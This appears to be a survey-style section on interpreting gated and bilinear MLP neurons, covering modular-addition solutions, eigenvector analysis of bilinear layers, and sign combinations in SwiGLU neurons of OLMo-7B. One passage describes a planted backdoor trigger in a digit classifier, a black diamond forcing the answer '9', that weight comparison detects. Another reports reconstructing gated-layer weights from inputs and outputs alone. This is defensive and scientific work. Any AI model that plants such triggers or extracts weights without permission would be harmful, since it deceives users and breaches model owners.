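Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve the task with one frequency per neuron. The network has two layers of weights, no attention and no biases, and it receives a and b as one-hot vectors, which are all zeros except for a single 1 marking the number. A neuron with frequency k adds cos(wa + φ₁) to cos(wb + φ₂) and squares the result, which gives

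1 + ½cos(2wa + 2φ₁) + ½cos(2wb + 2φ₂) + cos(w(a+b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(w(a−b) + φ₁ − φ₂)

The waves in a+b and a−b are again equally strong, each accounting for 40% of the neuron's variance. The two waves at double frequency make up the rest. This mixture therefore also occurs in layers without separate gate and up branches, so it can't explain a difference between gated and ungated neurons.

The output weights remove the unwanted terms. Each neuron adds to the score of every candidate answer c in proportion to cos(wc + φ₃), and Gromov sets φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂. Every neuron of frequency w then turns the wave in a+b into a cos(w(a+b−c)) term with the same phase, so these terms add up. The phases of all the other terms vary randomly from neuron to neuron, so those terms nearly cancel over many neurons. A wider network cancels them better, so in this solution extra neurons add more copies of the same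 frequencies rather than new features.

A neuron with a perfect Fourier score is therefore only part of the mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* makes this point about a similar kind of neuron. A single neuron most strongly favours one particular answer or a fixed set of answers, while a cluster of neurons with the same frequency can favour whichever answer is correct.

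Gromov also trained such networks on about half of the pairs, using plain gradient descent without regularisation. The weights became periodic, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero, more tightly when he used AdamW. The trained networks needed fewer neurons than the formula with random phases, presumably because training can adjust the phases to cancel better. Their spectra were somewhat noisier than the formula's. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports the same kind of periodic neuron in a network with 5,000 neurons that adds four numbers modulo 11. Gromov's weights also work with ReLU and GELU in place of squaring, although GELU needs a very wide layer.

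### Why training can favour a single frequency

Morwani and colleagues proved that, for addition modulo a prime p, a squaring network with at least 4(p−1) neurons must have one frequency per active neuron if it has the largest possible margin for weights of a fixed total size. The margin is the gap between the scores of the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer, taken on the worst input pair. In every such network, each active neuron's input and output weights are cosines of its frequency, with phases related as in Gromov's solution, and every frequency belongs to at least one neuron.

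A neuron contributes most to the average margin when all its weight is at one frequency. It has one set of weights for a, one for b and one for the output. Morwani and colleagues split each set into frequencies and show that the neuron's average contribution to the margin is proportional to a sum over frequencies. Each term multiplies three amplitudes, one from each set of weights, while the limit on total size applies to the sum of their squares. If a neuron contributes 1 with all its weight at one frequency, dividing that weight equally between two shrinks each amplitude by a factor of √2. Each product then falls to about 0.35, so together they contribute only about 0.71.

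This gives a reason for features to align with neurons, which the definition of a privileged basis requires and algebra alone does not provide. The calculation looks much the same for a bilinear neuron with separate gate and up weights, since its contribution also multiplies three amplitudes at each frequency. Such neurons would probably specialize in single frequencies too, although the theorem covers only squaring.

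In experiments with addition modulo 71 and 500 neurons, the strongest frequency held almost all the power in every squaring neuron's input weights, compared with about 90% in ReLU neurons. The neurons that multiply were, if anything, purer, which is the opposite of what Smithline and Mascioli found for gating. The two networks are hard to compare directly because the squaring network had an unusual weight penalty chosen to match the theorem, while the ReLU network had an ordinary one. These results also describe weights, whereas the concentration score describes activations.

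*Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) describes Gromov's construction as working in the limit of infinite width, while *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) calls the single-frequency solution exact for squaring neurons. These descriptions are compatible because random phases cancel perfectly only in the limit, while Morwani and colleagues choose the phases so that 4(p−1) neurons are enough, an average of eight per frequency.

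They also show that a network can be correct without single-frequency neurons. Their example uses two squaring neurons for each pair (a, b), or 25,538 neurons for addition modulo 113, and relies on the identity

xy = ¼(x+y)² − ¼(x−y)²

Here x is 1 if the first input is a and 0 otherwise, and y is 1 if the second input is b and 0 otherwise. Each pair of neurons detects one combination of inputs and writes out its answer, so the network is a lookup table that could store any operation. Every neuron's power is spread evenly over all frequencies. The network gets every answer right, but its margin is smaller, so training that maximises the margin would not produce it.

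Smithline and Mascioli's control experiments suggest that gated layers tolerate mixing particularly well. They froze the MLP at its random starting weights and trained the rest of the transformer on modular addition. Ungated networks averaged 3.9% accuracy and gated ones 58.5%, with a standard deviation of 46.4 points, so some of the gated runs must have come close to solving the task. Because the MLP weights were never trained, its neurons had no reason to line up with any frequency, but the surrounding layers could apparently still use random products of the right inputs.

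Morwani and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply directly to the gated transformers. For addition modulo 113, it requires 448 neurons and its solution uses all 56 frequencies, while the gated layers had 340 neurons and transformers usually use only a few frequencies. The more important difference is probably attention. Without attention, the hidden layer receives a and b separately, so any wave in a+b has to come from the layer's own multiplication. In a transformer, attention can supply waves in a+b before the MLP multiplies anything. When it does, a product of different frequencies lowers the score. The low scores may therefore come from gating combined with attention rather than gating alone.

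Smithline and Mascioli have already trained networks that could help test whether attention is responsible for the mixing. In another control, they froze attention at its random starting weights, which should leave it much less able to supply useful products, and the gated networks still reached 100% accuracy. If attention is responsible, the neurons in these networks should have higher Fourier concentration than those in the ordinary gated networks, but the paper reports only the accuracy of the frozen-attention networks.

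## Bilinear layers read from their weights

Principal components recovered clean waves from the gated layers of models trained on modular addition, but they are computed from activations, so they depend on which inputs a researcher runs. A bilinear layer has no activation function on its gate, so its output is a quadratic function of its input. Researchers can therefore use linear algebra on the weights alone to find which input directions matter, without examining any neuron.

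Sharkey (2023) argued for such layers in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*. If the input is a₁f₁ + a₂f₂, a mixture of two feature directions, the output is a sum of separate terms for f₁ with itself, f₂ with itself, and f₁ with f₂. Adding features adds pairs, but no term involves three features at once. In a ReLU layer, whether a neuron is on depends on all the active features together, so their effects don't separate in this way. The weights of a bilinear layer fit into a third-order tensor, a three-way table with one number for each combination of an output coordinate and two input coordinates. Sharkey hoped that a manageable set of interactions could explain a very large number of features, but left the experiments for later.

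Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran them, on image classifiers and small language models.

### One matrix for each output direction

Pick a direction o in the layer's output, such as the one that raises the score of the digit 5. If neuron j has gate row gⱼ, up row uⱼ and down column dⱼ, the layer's output along o is

Σⱼ (o·dⱼ)(gⱼ·x)(uⱼ·x)

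This is a weighted sum of products of pairs of input coordinates, so it equals xᵀQx for the matrix

Q = Σⱼ (o·dⱼ) · ½(gⱼuⱼᵀ + uⱼgⱼᵀ)

The second factor averages the two orders of multiplication. That makes Q symmetric without changing the output, because both rows multiply the same x. A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ, directions that it stretches by a factor λᵢ (the eigenvalue) without turning. In terms of these,

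xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)²

Each eigenvector contributes without cross terms, and those with the largest absolute eigenvalues matter most. The rewriting is exact unless a researcher drops the small eigenvalues.

In the smallest case, the inputs are two numbers, x and y, and one neuron multiplies them. Q has zeros on its diagonal and ½ in the other two entries. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue +½, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½, which gives

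xy = ½((x+y)/√2)² − ½((x−y)/√2)²

The neuron reads x and y, but the eigenvectors are their sum and difference. More generally, a neuron with gate row g and up row u has two eigenvectors, which point along g/|g| + u/|u| and g/|g| − u/|u|, with eigenvalues ½(g·u + |g||u|) and ½(g·u − |g||u|). Neither eigenvector is a row of the neuron, except when the two rows are parallel, in which case there is only one eigenvector, along their common direction.

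The method needs an output direction to start from, and in a classifier each class provides one. When none is available, Pearce and colleagues apply a singular value decomposition to the whole tensor to find the output directions that account for most of its weight.

### Digits

Pearce and colleagues trained classifiers with one bilinear layer on MNIST. Each digit's matrix had 512 eigenvalues, most of them negligible. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors responded to different positions of the horizontal stroke at the top, and the next two responded to the lower part of the digit. The negative eigenvectors were harder to interpret but generally matched strokes that a 5 shouldn't have. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

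These pictures depended on how the network was trained. Without added noise in the training images, the top eigenvectors concentrated on a few outlying pixels, a sign of overfitting. Moderate noise made the eigenvectors look like strokes and raised accuracy from 97.6% to 98.1%. The method is useful for spotting overfitting, but it doesn't guarantee readable eigenvectors.

The top eigenvectors were similar across separate training runs, with a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9, and wider networks generally agreed more. Brown and colleagues had found that the units of separately trained vision networks match poorly, and that widening the networks doesn't improve the match. The architectures and measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but both results could hold if separate runs learn similar functions but divide them among neurons differently.

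Pearce and colleagues also tried a task with a known answer, taken from a public interpretability challenge. An image was labeled "true" if it closely resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's photographic negative. In a bilinear network trained on these labels, one eigenvalue, 0.19, was much larger than the rest, and its eigenvector resembled the target picture. The task suits the method unusually well because (v·x)² is likewise large for both a pattern and its opposite.

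To test whether the eigenvectors matter causally, they were used to construct faint masks that could be added to any image. The masks reduced accuracy much more than shuffled versions of the same masks did, and they shifted the errors towards the digit each mask was meant to produce.

### Negation and other language features

A language model's middle layers have no class labels to supply output directions, so Pearce and colleagues took the directions from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The analysis is then no longer based purely on weights, because an SAE depends on the text used to train it.

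The main example comes from a six-layer bilinear transformer with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. One SAE feature in the fourth layer's output is active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely to come next. In a gloomy passage the next word is likely to be negative, but after "not" it is more likely to be positive, as in "it was not safe". The interactions in the weights resemble an AND gate. Input features for negation and negative sentiment interact strongly with each other but hardly at all with themselves, so both must be active for the output feature to activate.

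The matrix for this feature had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A negative-sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. Adding a negation feature strengthens the positive contribution. An approximation from these two eigenvectors correlated with the feature's true activation at 0.66, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit.

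A single multiplying neuron can also produce two eigenvalues of nearly equal size and opposite sign. The two-eigenvector part of the matrix factors exactly into one product, (p·x)(q·x), where p = √0.62·v₁ + √0.66·v₂ and q = √0.62·v₁ − √0.66·v₂. These two directions are almost perpendicular and may be easier to interpret than the eigenvectors if one stands for negation and the other for sentiment. One neuron could compute this product, or the outputs of hundreds could add up to it. The paper doesn't report which, and the eigenvectors would be the same either way.

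Beyond this example, Pearce and colleagues approximated SAE features in three models, the largest with 335 million parameters. With one eigenvector per feature, the correlation between the approximation and the feature's actual activation averaged about 0.65. With two, it exceeded 0.75 for most features. These correlations cover only inputs where the feature was active, so they provide little information about how often the approximation wrongly predicts activity. They also depend on how long the SAE was trained. In a separate test on the largest model, training the SAE 16 times longer raised the average two-eigenvector correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. An SAE that looks adequate by the usual measures can therefore make the layer seem much more complicated than it is.

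### What it costs, and later work

Pearce and colleagues found, as Shazeer had, that bilinear layers do slightly worse than SwiGLU. In their six-layer model, with the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 for the bilinear version and 1.321 for SwiGLU. SwiGLU could reach the bilinear model's loss with 6% fewer passes. With the same training time, the gap shrank to 0.001 (1.337 for bilinear and 1.336 for SwiGLU), because the bilinear layer is faster to compute.

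Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained models with about 500 million parameters to a fixed loss and found the two layers basically equal. Smaller models with polynomial versions of some transformer parts did much worse than standard ones. Riggs suspected the training recipe, which was tuned for standard models of that size. These results make bilinear layers a reasonable choice for research models, but none comes from a model at frontier scale.

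Few researchers have taken up the approach. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) counts three substantive works on interpretability, including Pearce and colleagues' paper. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) extends the analysis to stacks of bilinear layers, so far in small models. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) keeps the multiplication but learns new units. Each latent is a product of two linear functions of the input, the same form as a bilinear neuron.

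Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, used the tensor to measure how similar two networks' functions are. In one test, they trained a digit classifier to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. The trigger worked 96% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 81%. Comparing the network's outputs on ordinary images before and after this training showed little change, but comparing the tensors revealed the change without using any images.

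They also trained a bilinear layer with 64 neurons and no attention on addition modulo 113. Its frequencies kept changing until near the end of training, well after the network reached perfect accuracy on held-out pairs. If attention causes the mixing of frequencies that Smithline and Mascioli measured, the neurons in this network should be purer than theirs. The paper doesn't settle this, because it tracks frequencies in the embeddings and doesn't score single neurons.

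### Does the function determine the neurons?

The function computed by a single output doesn't determine which directions the neurons read. Suppose one neuron computes x², another computes y², and both have an output weight of 1. Their sum, x² + y², is the squared distance from the origin, which rotation leaves unchanged, so two neurons reading any rotated pair of axes compute the same function. For example, if p = (x+y)/√2 and q = (x−y)/√2, then p² + q² = x² + y². The eigenvectors of Q, the matrix of this quadratic form, are also arbitrary here, because Q is the identity matrix and every direction is an eigenvector.

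Unequal weights don't prevent such a rotation, since x² + 2y² equals x² + (√2·y)² and one can rotate x and √2·y instead. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a bilinear layer allows only reordering and rescaling, because that finding covers changes that work for any weights, while the rotation relies on having only one output to preserve.

Several outputs constrain the neurons more than one does, because the same neurons have to produce all of them. As Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues note, the layer's tensor is a sum with one term per neuron, each built from a gate row, an up row and a down column. This is a CP decomposition. Unlike a matrix, which can be split into such terms in infinitely many ways, a three-way tensor often has a unique decomposition. Kruskal's theorem gives a sufficient condition, based on the largest k for which every choice of k vectors from a set is linearly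 independent. If the values of k for the gate rows, up rows and down columns add up to at least 2r + 2, where r is the number of neurons, the decomposition is unique apart from reordering and rescaling.

In the example, r = 2, so the values must add up to at least 6. The gate rows and up rows contribute 2 each, but the down columns contribute only 1 because they are parallel, so the total is 5 and the condition fails. If the two neurons wrote to different output directions, the total would be 6 and the condition would hold.

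The condition fails at realistic widths. In a layer that reads and writes d-dimensional vectors, none of the three values can exceed d, so the condition allows at most about 1.5 neurons per dimension of the residual stream. Pearce and colleagues' six-layer model has 512 dimensions and 2,048 neurons per layer, so the values add up to at most 1,536, but the theorem requires 4,098. Their digit classifier could narrowly meet the condition, because its values can add up to 1,034 (512 + 512 + 10) and it needs 1,026, but only if its weights are in general position.

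A decomposition can still be unique when a sufficient condition for uniqueness fails. Later theorems show that almost every tensor has a unique decomposition if the number of terms stays below a limit that grows with the square of the dimension. Here that limit is well above the number of neurons, 2,048. But the theorems don't guarantee uniqueness for weights with special relationships, which training can produce.

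In Gromov's solution to modular addition, for example, all the rows for one frequency lie in a four-dimensional space, spanned by the sine and cosine of wa and wb, and all the columns lie in a plane. If many neurons share a frequency, Kruskal's three values add up to at most 4 + 4 + 2 = 10, which satisfies his condition for only four neurons. The neurons here are interchangeable. Gromov chose their phases at random, so two draws give different neurons but, in a wide enough layer, nearly the same function. The phases of individual neurons are therefore not meaningful, unlike the set of frequencies.

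There is a further complication. Kruskal's theorem is about the tensor, and the function doesn't fully determine the tensor. As Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain, only its symmetric part, the average over the two orders of the inputs, affects the output. Suppose that two neurons compute x² and y² and write them to different directions, d₁ and d₂. The tensor's decomposition is unique, but

d₁x² + d₂y² = (d₁ + d₂)x² − d₂(x−y)(x+y)

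so a layer whose neurons compute x² and (x−y)(x+y) has exactly the same function.

This trick works because a difference of two squares is a product. It wouldn't work for typical neurons in a high-dimensional space, since the sum of two unrelated products can't be written as one product. A quadratic function with 512 inputs and 512 outputs also has about 67 million independent coefficients, while 2,048 neurons have only about 3.1 million adjustable numbers after allowing for rescaling. This gap suggests, but doesn't prove, that a wide bilinear layer's function determines its neurons when their weights are unrelated. The eigenvector method can't use this constraint because it examines one output direction at a time.

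### What the activation function adds

Since SiLU(z) = z·sigmoid(z), a SwiGLU layer computes

Σⱼ sigmoid(gⱼ·x)(gⱼ·x)(uⱼ·x)dⱼ

SwiGLU is a bilinear layer with each neuron's term multiplied by its own sigmoid, a number between 0 and 1. In *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc*, the blogger guydar derives this and argues that the gates give SwiGLU an additional privileged basis, which should help interpretability. guydar describes the post's ideas as untested.

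In the two-neuron example, if each neuron's gate and up rows are equal, the SwiGLU version computes x²·sigmoid(x) + y²·sigmoid(y), which is about 3.52 at x = 2, y = 0. Rotating the axes the neurons read by 45 degrees changes the output to about 3.22, whereas the bilinear layer gives 4 in both cases. Each sigmoid varies only along its own neuron's gate row, so neurons with other gate rows generally can't reproduce it.

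When neurons in a SwiGLU layer have the same gate row, they share a sigmoid, so their up rows can still be mixed, with compensating changes to their down columns, without changing the layer's function. In pairs of neurons with opposite gate rows, the sigmoids can cancel to leave an exact product, as described earlier, which restores the freedom of a bilinear layer. Otherwise, the function constrains the choice of neurons much more in a SwiGLU layer than in a bilinear one.

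Experiments support this. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, reconstructed single gated layers from their inputs and outputs alone. In a high-precision test on part of a Llama layer, they recovered the gate directions of all 8,192 neurons. But in tests at the lower precision that models normally use, they did not reproduce every stored weight.

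This strengthens the claim that the architecture singles out the neuron axes, but not the claim that features align with them.

### How far the bilinear analysis carries over to SwiGLU

Part of it carries over exactly. The sigmoid equals ½ + ½tanh(z/2), so a SwiGLU layer is half the corresponding bilinear layer plus a remainder:

½ Σⱼ (gⱼ·x)(uⱼ·x)dⱼ + ½ Σⱼ tanh(gⱼ·x/2)(gⱼ·x)(uⱼ·x)dⱼ

Replacing x with −x leaves the first sum unchanged and reverses the sign of the second. As Shi and Fu point out, averaging the layer's outputs at x and −x therefore gives exactly half the bilinear layer's output, and the eigenvectors describe that average perfectly.

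But a language model that receives x as an input may never receive −x. The remainder is small only when gate inputs are close to zero. If a neuron's gate and up inputs are independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1, the bilinear half accounts for about 70% of the neuron's mean squared activation. That share falls towards 50% as gate inputs grow, because the sigmoid then acts as a switch that either passes the whole product or blocks it. The weight-based Fourier score that Smithline and Mascioli used has the same limitation.

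The analysis can still hold locally when gates switch neurons on and off. *Divine Benevolence is an x²* (2026) describes gated layers with ReLU on the gate as piecewise quadratic. Within a region where the same neurons are on, the layer is exactly a bilinear layer made of those neurons, and its eigenvectors are exact. A SwiGLU layer behaves similarly when its gate inputs are large. But a wide layer has an enormous number of regions, and identifying an input's region requires checking the neurons' gates.

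Another option is to fit the best quadratic function to the layer. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for this fit, for both gated and ordinary layers, assuming the inputs follow a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians. The same eigenvector analysis applies to the resulting function. Quadratic approximations explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs of a ReLU network trained to classify MNIST digits. A mixture of Gaussians imitates those digits well, but the residual stream of a language model, which has a few huge coordinates, is a much harder case.

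Pearce and colleagues converted TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters, into a bilinear model. They replaced its gate function with z·sigmoid(βz) and lowered β from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of further training. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always ½, so the layer is bilinear. After another 280 million tokens the loss was 2.217, compared with 2.168 for a copy that kept its activation function through the same training, and the gap was still shrinking. Eigenvectors describe the converted layers exactly, but they explain the original model only if it computed things in the same way, which Pearce and colleagues did not test.

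## Single gated neurons in pretrained language models

Researchers can also study the neurons of a pretrained gated model one at a time, without changing the model. They compare each neuron's three weight vectors (its gate row, up row and down column) with one another and with the model's vocabulary, and look at the text that activates the neuron.

### Four sign combinations

SiLU keeps the sign of its input, so a SwiGLU neuron's gate branch can be positive or negative. Its up branch can also be either, which gives four sign combinations. In the table, the input to SiLU is 2 or −2 and the up branch is 3 or −3.

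| SiLU input | Up branch | Activation | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | Adds the down column |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 | Subtracts the down column |
| −2 | 3 | −0.72 | Subtracts a little of it |
| −2 | −3 | 0.72 | Adds a little of it |

An activation is positive when both branches are positive or both are negative, and the two cases can occur on very different text. When both are negative, the activation is usually small, because SiLU never goes below about −0.28 but has no upper limit. If a researcher lists the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, nearly all of them will therefore come from the case where both branches are positive (the first row of the table). Neuroscope, a website Neel Nanda made in 2022, shows such lists.

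At least some models use negative gates for something specific, even though these gates are weak. Treating SiLU and GELU as if they were ReLU, as researchers often do, can therefore be a mistake. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong et al., 2026) studied a small group of neurons whose inputs to the activation function have a very non-Gaussian distribution. Removing only the negative inputs of these neurons damaged the model's grammar. A control ablation that raised perplexity by the same amount did more damage on tests unrelated to grammar.

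### What neurons write back

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) classifies every neuron in 12 gated models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, using only the cosines between each neuron's three weight vectors. It counts a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5.

A neuron computes the same function if its up row and down column both change sign. The sign of the cosine between those two vectors is therefore meaningful, but only the size of the cosine between the gate row and the down column matters. This leaves six classes. The counts are for OLMo-7B, which has 352,256 neurons.

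| Class | Up row and down column | Gate row and down column | Neurons in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Similar | Aligned | 260 (0.1%) |
| Depletion | Opposite | Aligned | 847 (0.2%) |
| Conditional enrichment | Similar | Near-perpendicular | 122,347 (34.7%) |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite | Near-perpendicular | 12,483 (3.5%) |
| Proportional change | Near-perpendicular | Aligned | 23,942 (6.8%) |
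| Orthogonal output | Near-perpendicular | Near-perpendicular | 192,377 (54.6%) |

Suppose a neuron's up row and down column both represent the word "review", and its gate row responds when the next word is likely to be a verb. When the gate is open, this conditional enrichment neuron strengthens any signal for or against "review" already in the residual stream. A conditional depletion neuron would weaken that signal.

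Neurons in every class except orthogonal output write back a direction they read. In Llama-3.2-3B, these neurons make up 25% of all neurons, and up to 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of them are conditional enrichment neurons.

These shares can't be due to chance, because the cosine between two random directions in OLMo-7B's 4,096-dimensional residual stream is typically about 0.016. But a cosine of 0.5 is still a loose match, with only a quarter of the down column's squared length lying along the direction the neuron reads. Gerstner and Schütze almost never found cosines close to 1 or −1, and concluded that these neurons add related information instead of copying what they read. For example, a neuron might read "Ireland" and write something closer to "Dublin". The orthogonal output neurons didn't form a separate cluster around zero, so the cut-off divides a continuum.

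In all 12 models, the median cosine between a neuron's up row and down column was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. The pattern is quite different in ungated models. Gerstner and Schütze point out that depletion-like neurons in GPT-2 are mostly in the earlier layers. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) found that 83% of neurons in an ungated model with 405 million parameters write against the direction they read, compared with half before training.

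Part of this difference may come from the measure. Oh and colleagues define what a neuron reads as the direction in which a small change to the residual stream most increases its activation, averaged over real text. For an ungated neuron, this nearly always gives the same sign as the weights alone. If z is the input to a gated neuron's SiLU and u is its up branch, the direction is instead

SiLU′(z)·u·(gate row) + SiLU(z)·(up row)

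before allowing for normalisation. When z is negative, SiLU(z) is negative too, so the second term points against the up row. A conditional enrichment neuron then weakly depletes the direction it would otherwise enrich. This could happen often, because Gerstner and Schütze also report that in OLMo-7B, the higher a neuron's cosine between up row and down column, the less often its gate tends to be positive. In the first layers of OLMo-1B, another gated model, Oh and colleagues found that the weights suggest amplification while the measured effect is the opposite. "Enrichment" therefore describes what a neuron does when its gate opens, which may not be what it does on most tokens.

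### Double checking

In all 12 models, the gate row and up row of most neurons are close to perpendicular. One might conclude that a typical neuron multiplies two unrelated quantities, which would make its activation hard to interpret. But two perpendicular vectors can both resemble a third. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and u = (1, 1)

The cosine between w₁ and w₂ is 0, but each has a cosine of about 0.71 with u. If w₁ is the gate row and w₂ is the up row, an input along u makes both branches positive. The two branches detect u from different evidence, which Gerstner and Schütze call "double checking".

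Double checking makes a neuron more selective. If both rows were (1, 0), the neuron would respond strongly to any input with a large positive first coordinate, whatever the second coordinate. With perpendicular rows, a strong positive activation requires both coordinates to be positive, which is true in a quarter of the plane instead of half.

Neuron 4180 in layer 29 of OLMo-7B is usually written 29.4180, counting layers and neurons from zero. Its gate and up rows have a cosine of only −0.03, but "here" is among the tokens that best match both. The gate row also matches "therein", and the up row also matches "in". The neuron promotes "there" and activates most strongly on the text "here or".

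A neuron's gate can also open while its up branch is negative. All three weight vectors of neuron 25.8607 relate to cities, and it activates on "Paris". When its up branch is negative and its gate is open, it promotes related words that aren't about cities, such as those for national governments. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that this is useful when "Paris" means the French government.

These examples show that a neuron can respond to one thing even when its rows are nearly perpendicular, but not how common double checking is. Random rows in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so the low cosines need no special explanation. Counting double-checking neurons would require showing that both rows of each neuron resemble some third direction that the model uses, which Gerstner and Schütze did only for individual cases.

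Multiplying a gated neuron's two branches can make the neuron harder to interpret in one task and easier in another. In the modular addition experiments, the product of waves with different frequencies contained neither of the original frequencies. But if the two branches carry different evidence for the same word or topic, their product is large and positive mainly when that word or topic is present.

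### The neuron for "again"

Gerstner and Schütze (2026) released *GLUScope*, a tool for examining the four sign combinations separately. They ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and counted how often each combination occurred for every neuron. For each combination, they stored the 16 texts with the strongest activations. Its website covers only a few selected neurons, but anyone can generate pages for others from the stored data.

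Their main example is neuron 31.9634, in the last layer. Its down column closely matches the output weights for "again". Its gate and up rows both point roughly opposite to the down column, and the cosine between the two rows is about 0.72. Because the rows are so similar, the two branches should usually have the same sign.

The gate was positive and the up branch negative for 67.7% of tokens. If the residual stream had no preferred direction, a cosine of 0.72 would produce this combination only about 12% of the time. Most inputs must therefore share some component that pushes the gate up and the up branch down. This component can't be identified from a single neuron's weights, because it depends on the inputs the rest of the model supplies.

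Here is what the strongest examples look like for each combination:

- **Gate positive, up negative (67.7%).** Activations reach −5.12, so the neuron suppresses "again". The next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later".
- **Both positive.** Activations reach 3.48. The strongest is on "door", followed by "often", and the next is on the end of "volcanoes", followed by "body". There is no obvious pattern.
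- **Gate negative, up positive.** There is no obvious pattern here either. Together with the both-positive case, this accounts for about 15% of tokens.
- **Both negative (17.34%).** Activations never exceed 1.58. In many of the strongest examples, "again" is the correct next word or a plausible one, as after "once".

The last case makes sense given the weights. When the residual stream already favours "again", the gate and up rows both give negative values, because they point away from the "again" direction. Their product is positive, so the neuron adds more of that direction. Since SiLU can't go below −0.28, even a modest activation of 1.58 requires a strong up-branch signal, of about −5.7 or lower.

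A list of top activations would contain "door" and "volcanoes" but miss "again". Adding the most negative activations would reveal the adverbs, but still not the cases where the neuron promotes "again". A per-neuron probe for "again" could also fail, because the relevant activations are positive but small, and the same neuron has larger positive activations for other reasons. This can happen even if no other neuron shares the feature. Multiplying the two branches discards their individual signs, so a probe that reads the branches separately could find what a probe on the activation misses.

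This interpretation can't explain most of the 17.34%, because "again" isn't a plausible next word at one token in six. The 16 strongest examples provide little evidence about the rest. Gerstner and Schütze also didn't ablate the neuron. It is in the last layer, where only a final normalisation separates its output from the token scores, so its weights are good evidence for which words it promotes, but not for how much the model's predictions depend on it.

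#### Why the two papers give opposite signs

The 2025 paper describes the same neuron with a down column that points away from "again" and an up row that points towards it. It gives the cosine between the gate row and the up row as −0.7164. The largest positive activation is 5.12, on text followed by "Meanwhile", and the largest negative one is −3.48, on "door". GLUScope gives these two activations with opposite signs, as −5.12 and 3.48.

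The two descriptions differ only by a joint sign flip of the up row and the down column. The flip changes the sign of every activation and of the cosine between the gate row and the up row, but leaves the cosine between the up row and the down column at −0.8542. All the reported values are consistent with this flip.

GLUScope preprocesses the weights before recording signs. It probably chooses signs so that the gate row and up row have a positive cosine, which is true of this neuron only after the flip. Such a convention makes neurons easier to compare, but anyone who combines activation data from one source with weights from another needs to check that both use the same signs. If the signs differ, a neuron that suppresses a word will seem to promote it.

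#### How the examples were chosen

Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that critics could accuse them of cherry-picking. For their six main case studies, including 31.9634, they considered only prediction and suppression neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) introduced these categories for an ungated model. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a small set of tokens, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers them.

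In OLMo-7B, 1,729 neurons met the criterion, about 0.5% of the total. For five of the six classes, Gerstner and Schütze then chose the neuron with the most extreme effect on a few tokens, and for orthogonal output they chose the clearest suppression neuron. All six are in the last four layers. Neuron 31.9634 is unusual even in this group because its gate and up rows are strongly aligned, unlike those of most neurons. The case studies are evidence that some single gated neurons have an understandable role and that signs can make it hard to see, but they don't show what share of neurons would be as clear.

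### Splitting one neuron into several directions

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is hard to describe even with the signs separated. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that splits each of a neuron's weight vectors into simpler parts using only the weights.

ROTATE multiplies a weight vector w by the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to turn its final residual stream into a score for each token. If w relates to one clear concept, a few tokens should have extreme scores and the rest should be near zero. Kurtosis measures how strongly the scores follow this pattern, as it did for the coordinates of the residual stream. To check this, Avrahamy and colleagues looked at neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts. The median neuron in this group had higher kurtosis than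 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

For each weight vector, ROTATE then does the following:

1. It searches for a vector v, of the same length as w, that minimises 1 − cos(v, w) − λ·log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores). The cosine keeps v close to w, and the kurtosis term favours a few extreme tokens.
2. It saves v as a "vocabulary channel".
3. It hides the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again, 50 times in all.

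Without the third step, nearly every search finds the same direction. ROTATE obtains v by reflecting w, and a suitable reflection can turn any vector into any other of the same length, so this amounts to a search over all directions. The name is a little misleading, because the method finds separate channels for each neuron rather than rotating the layer's neuron basis.

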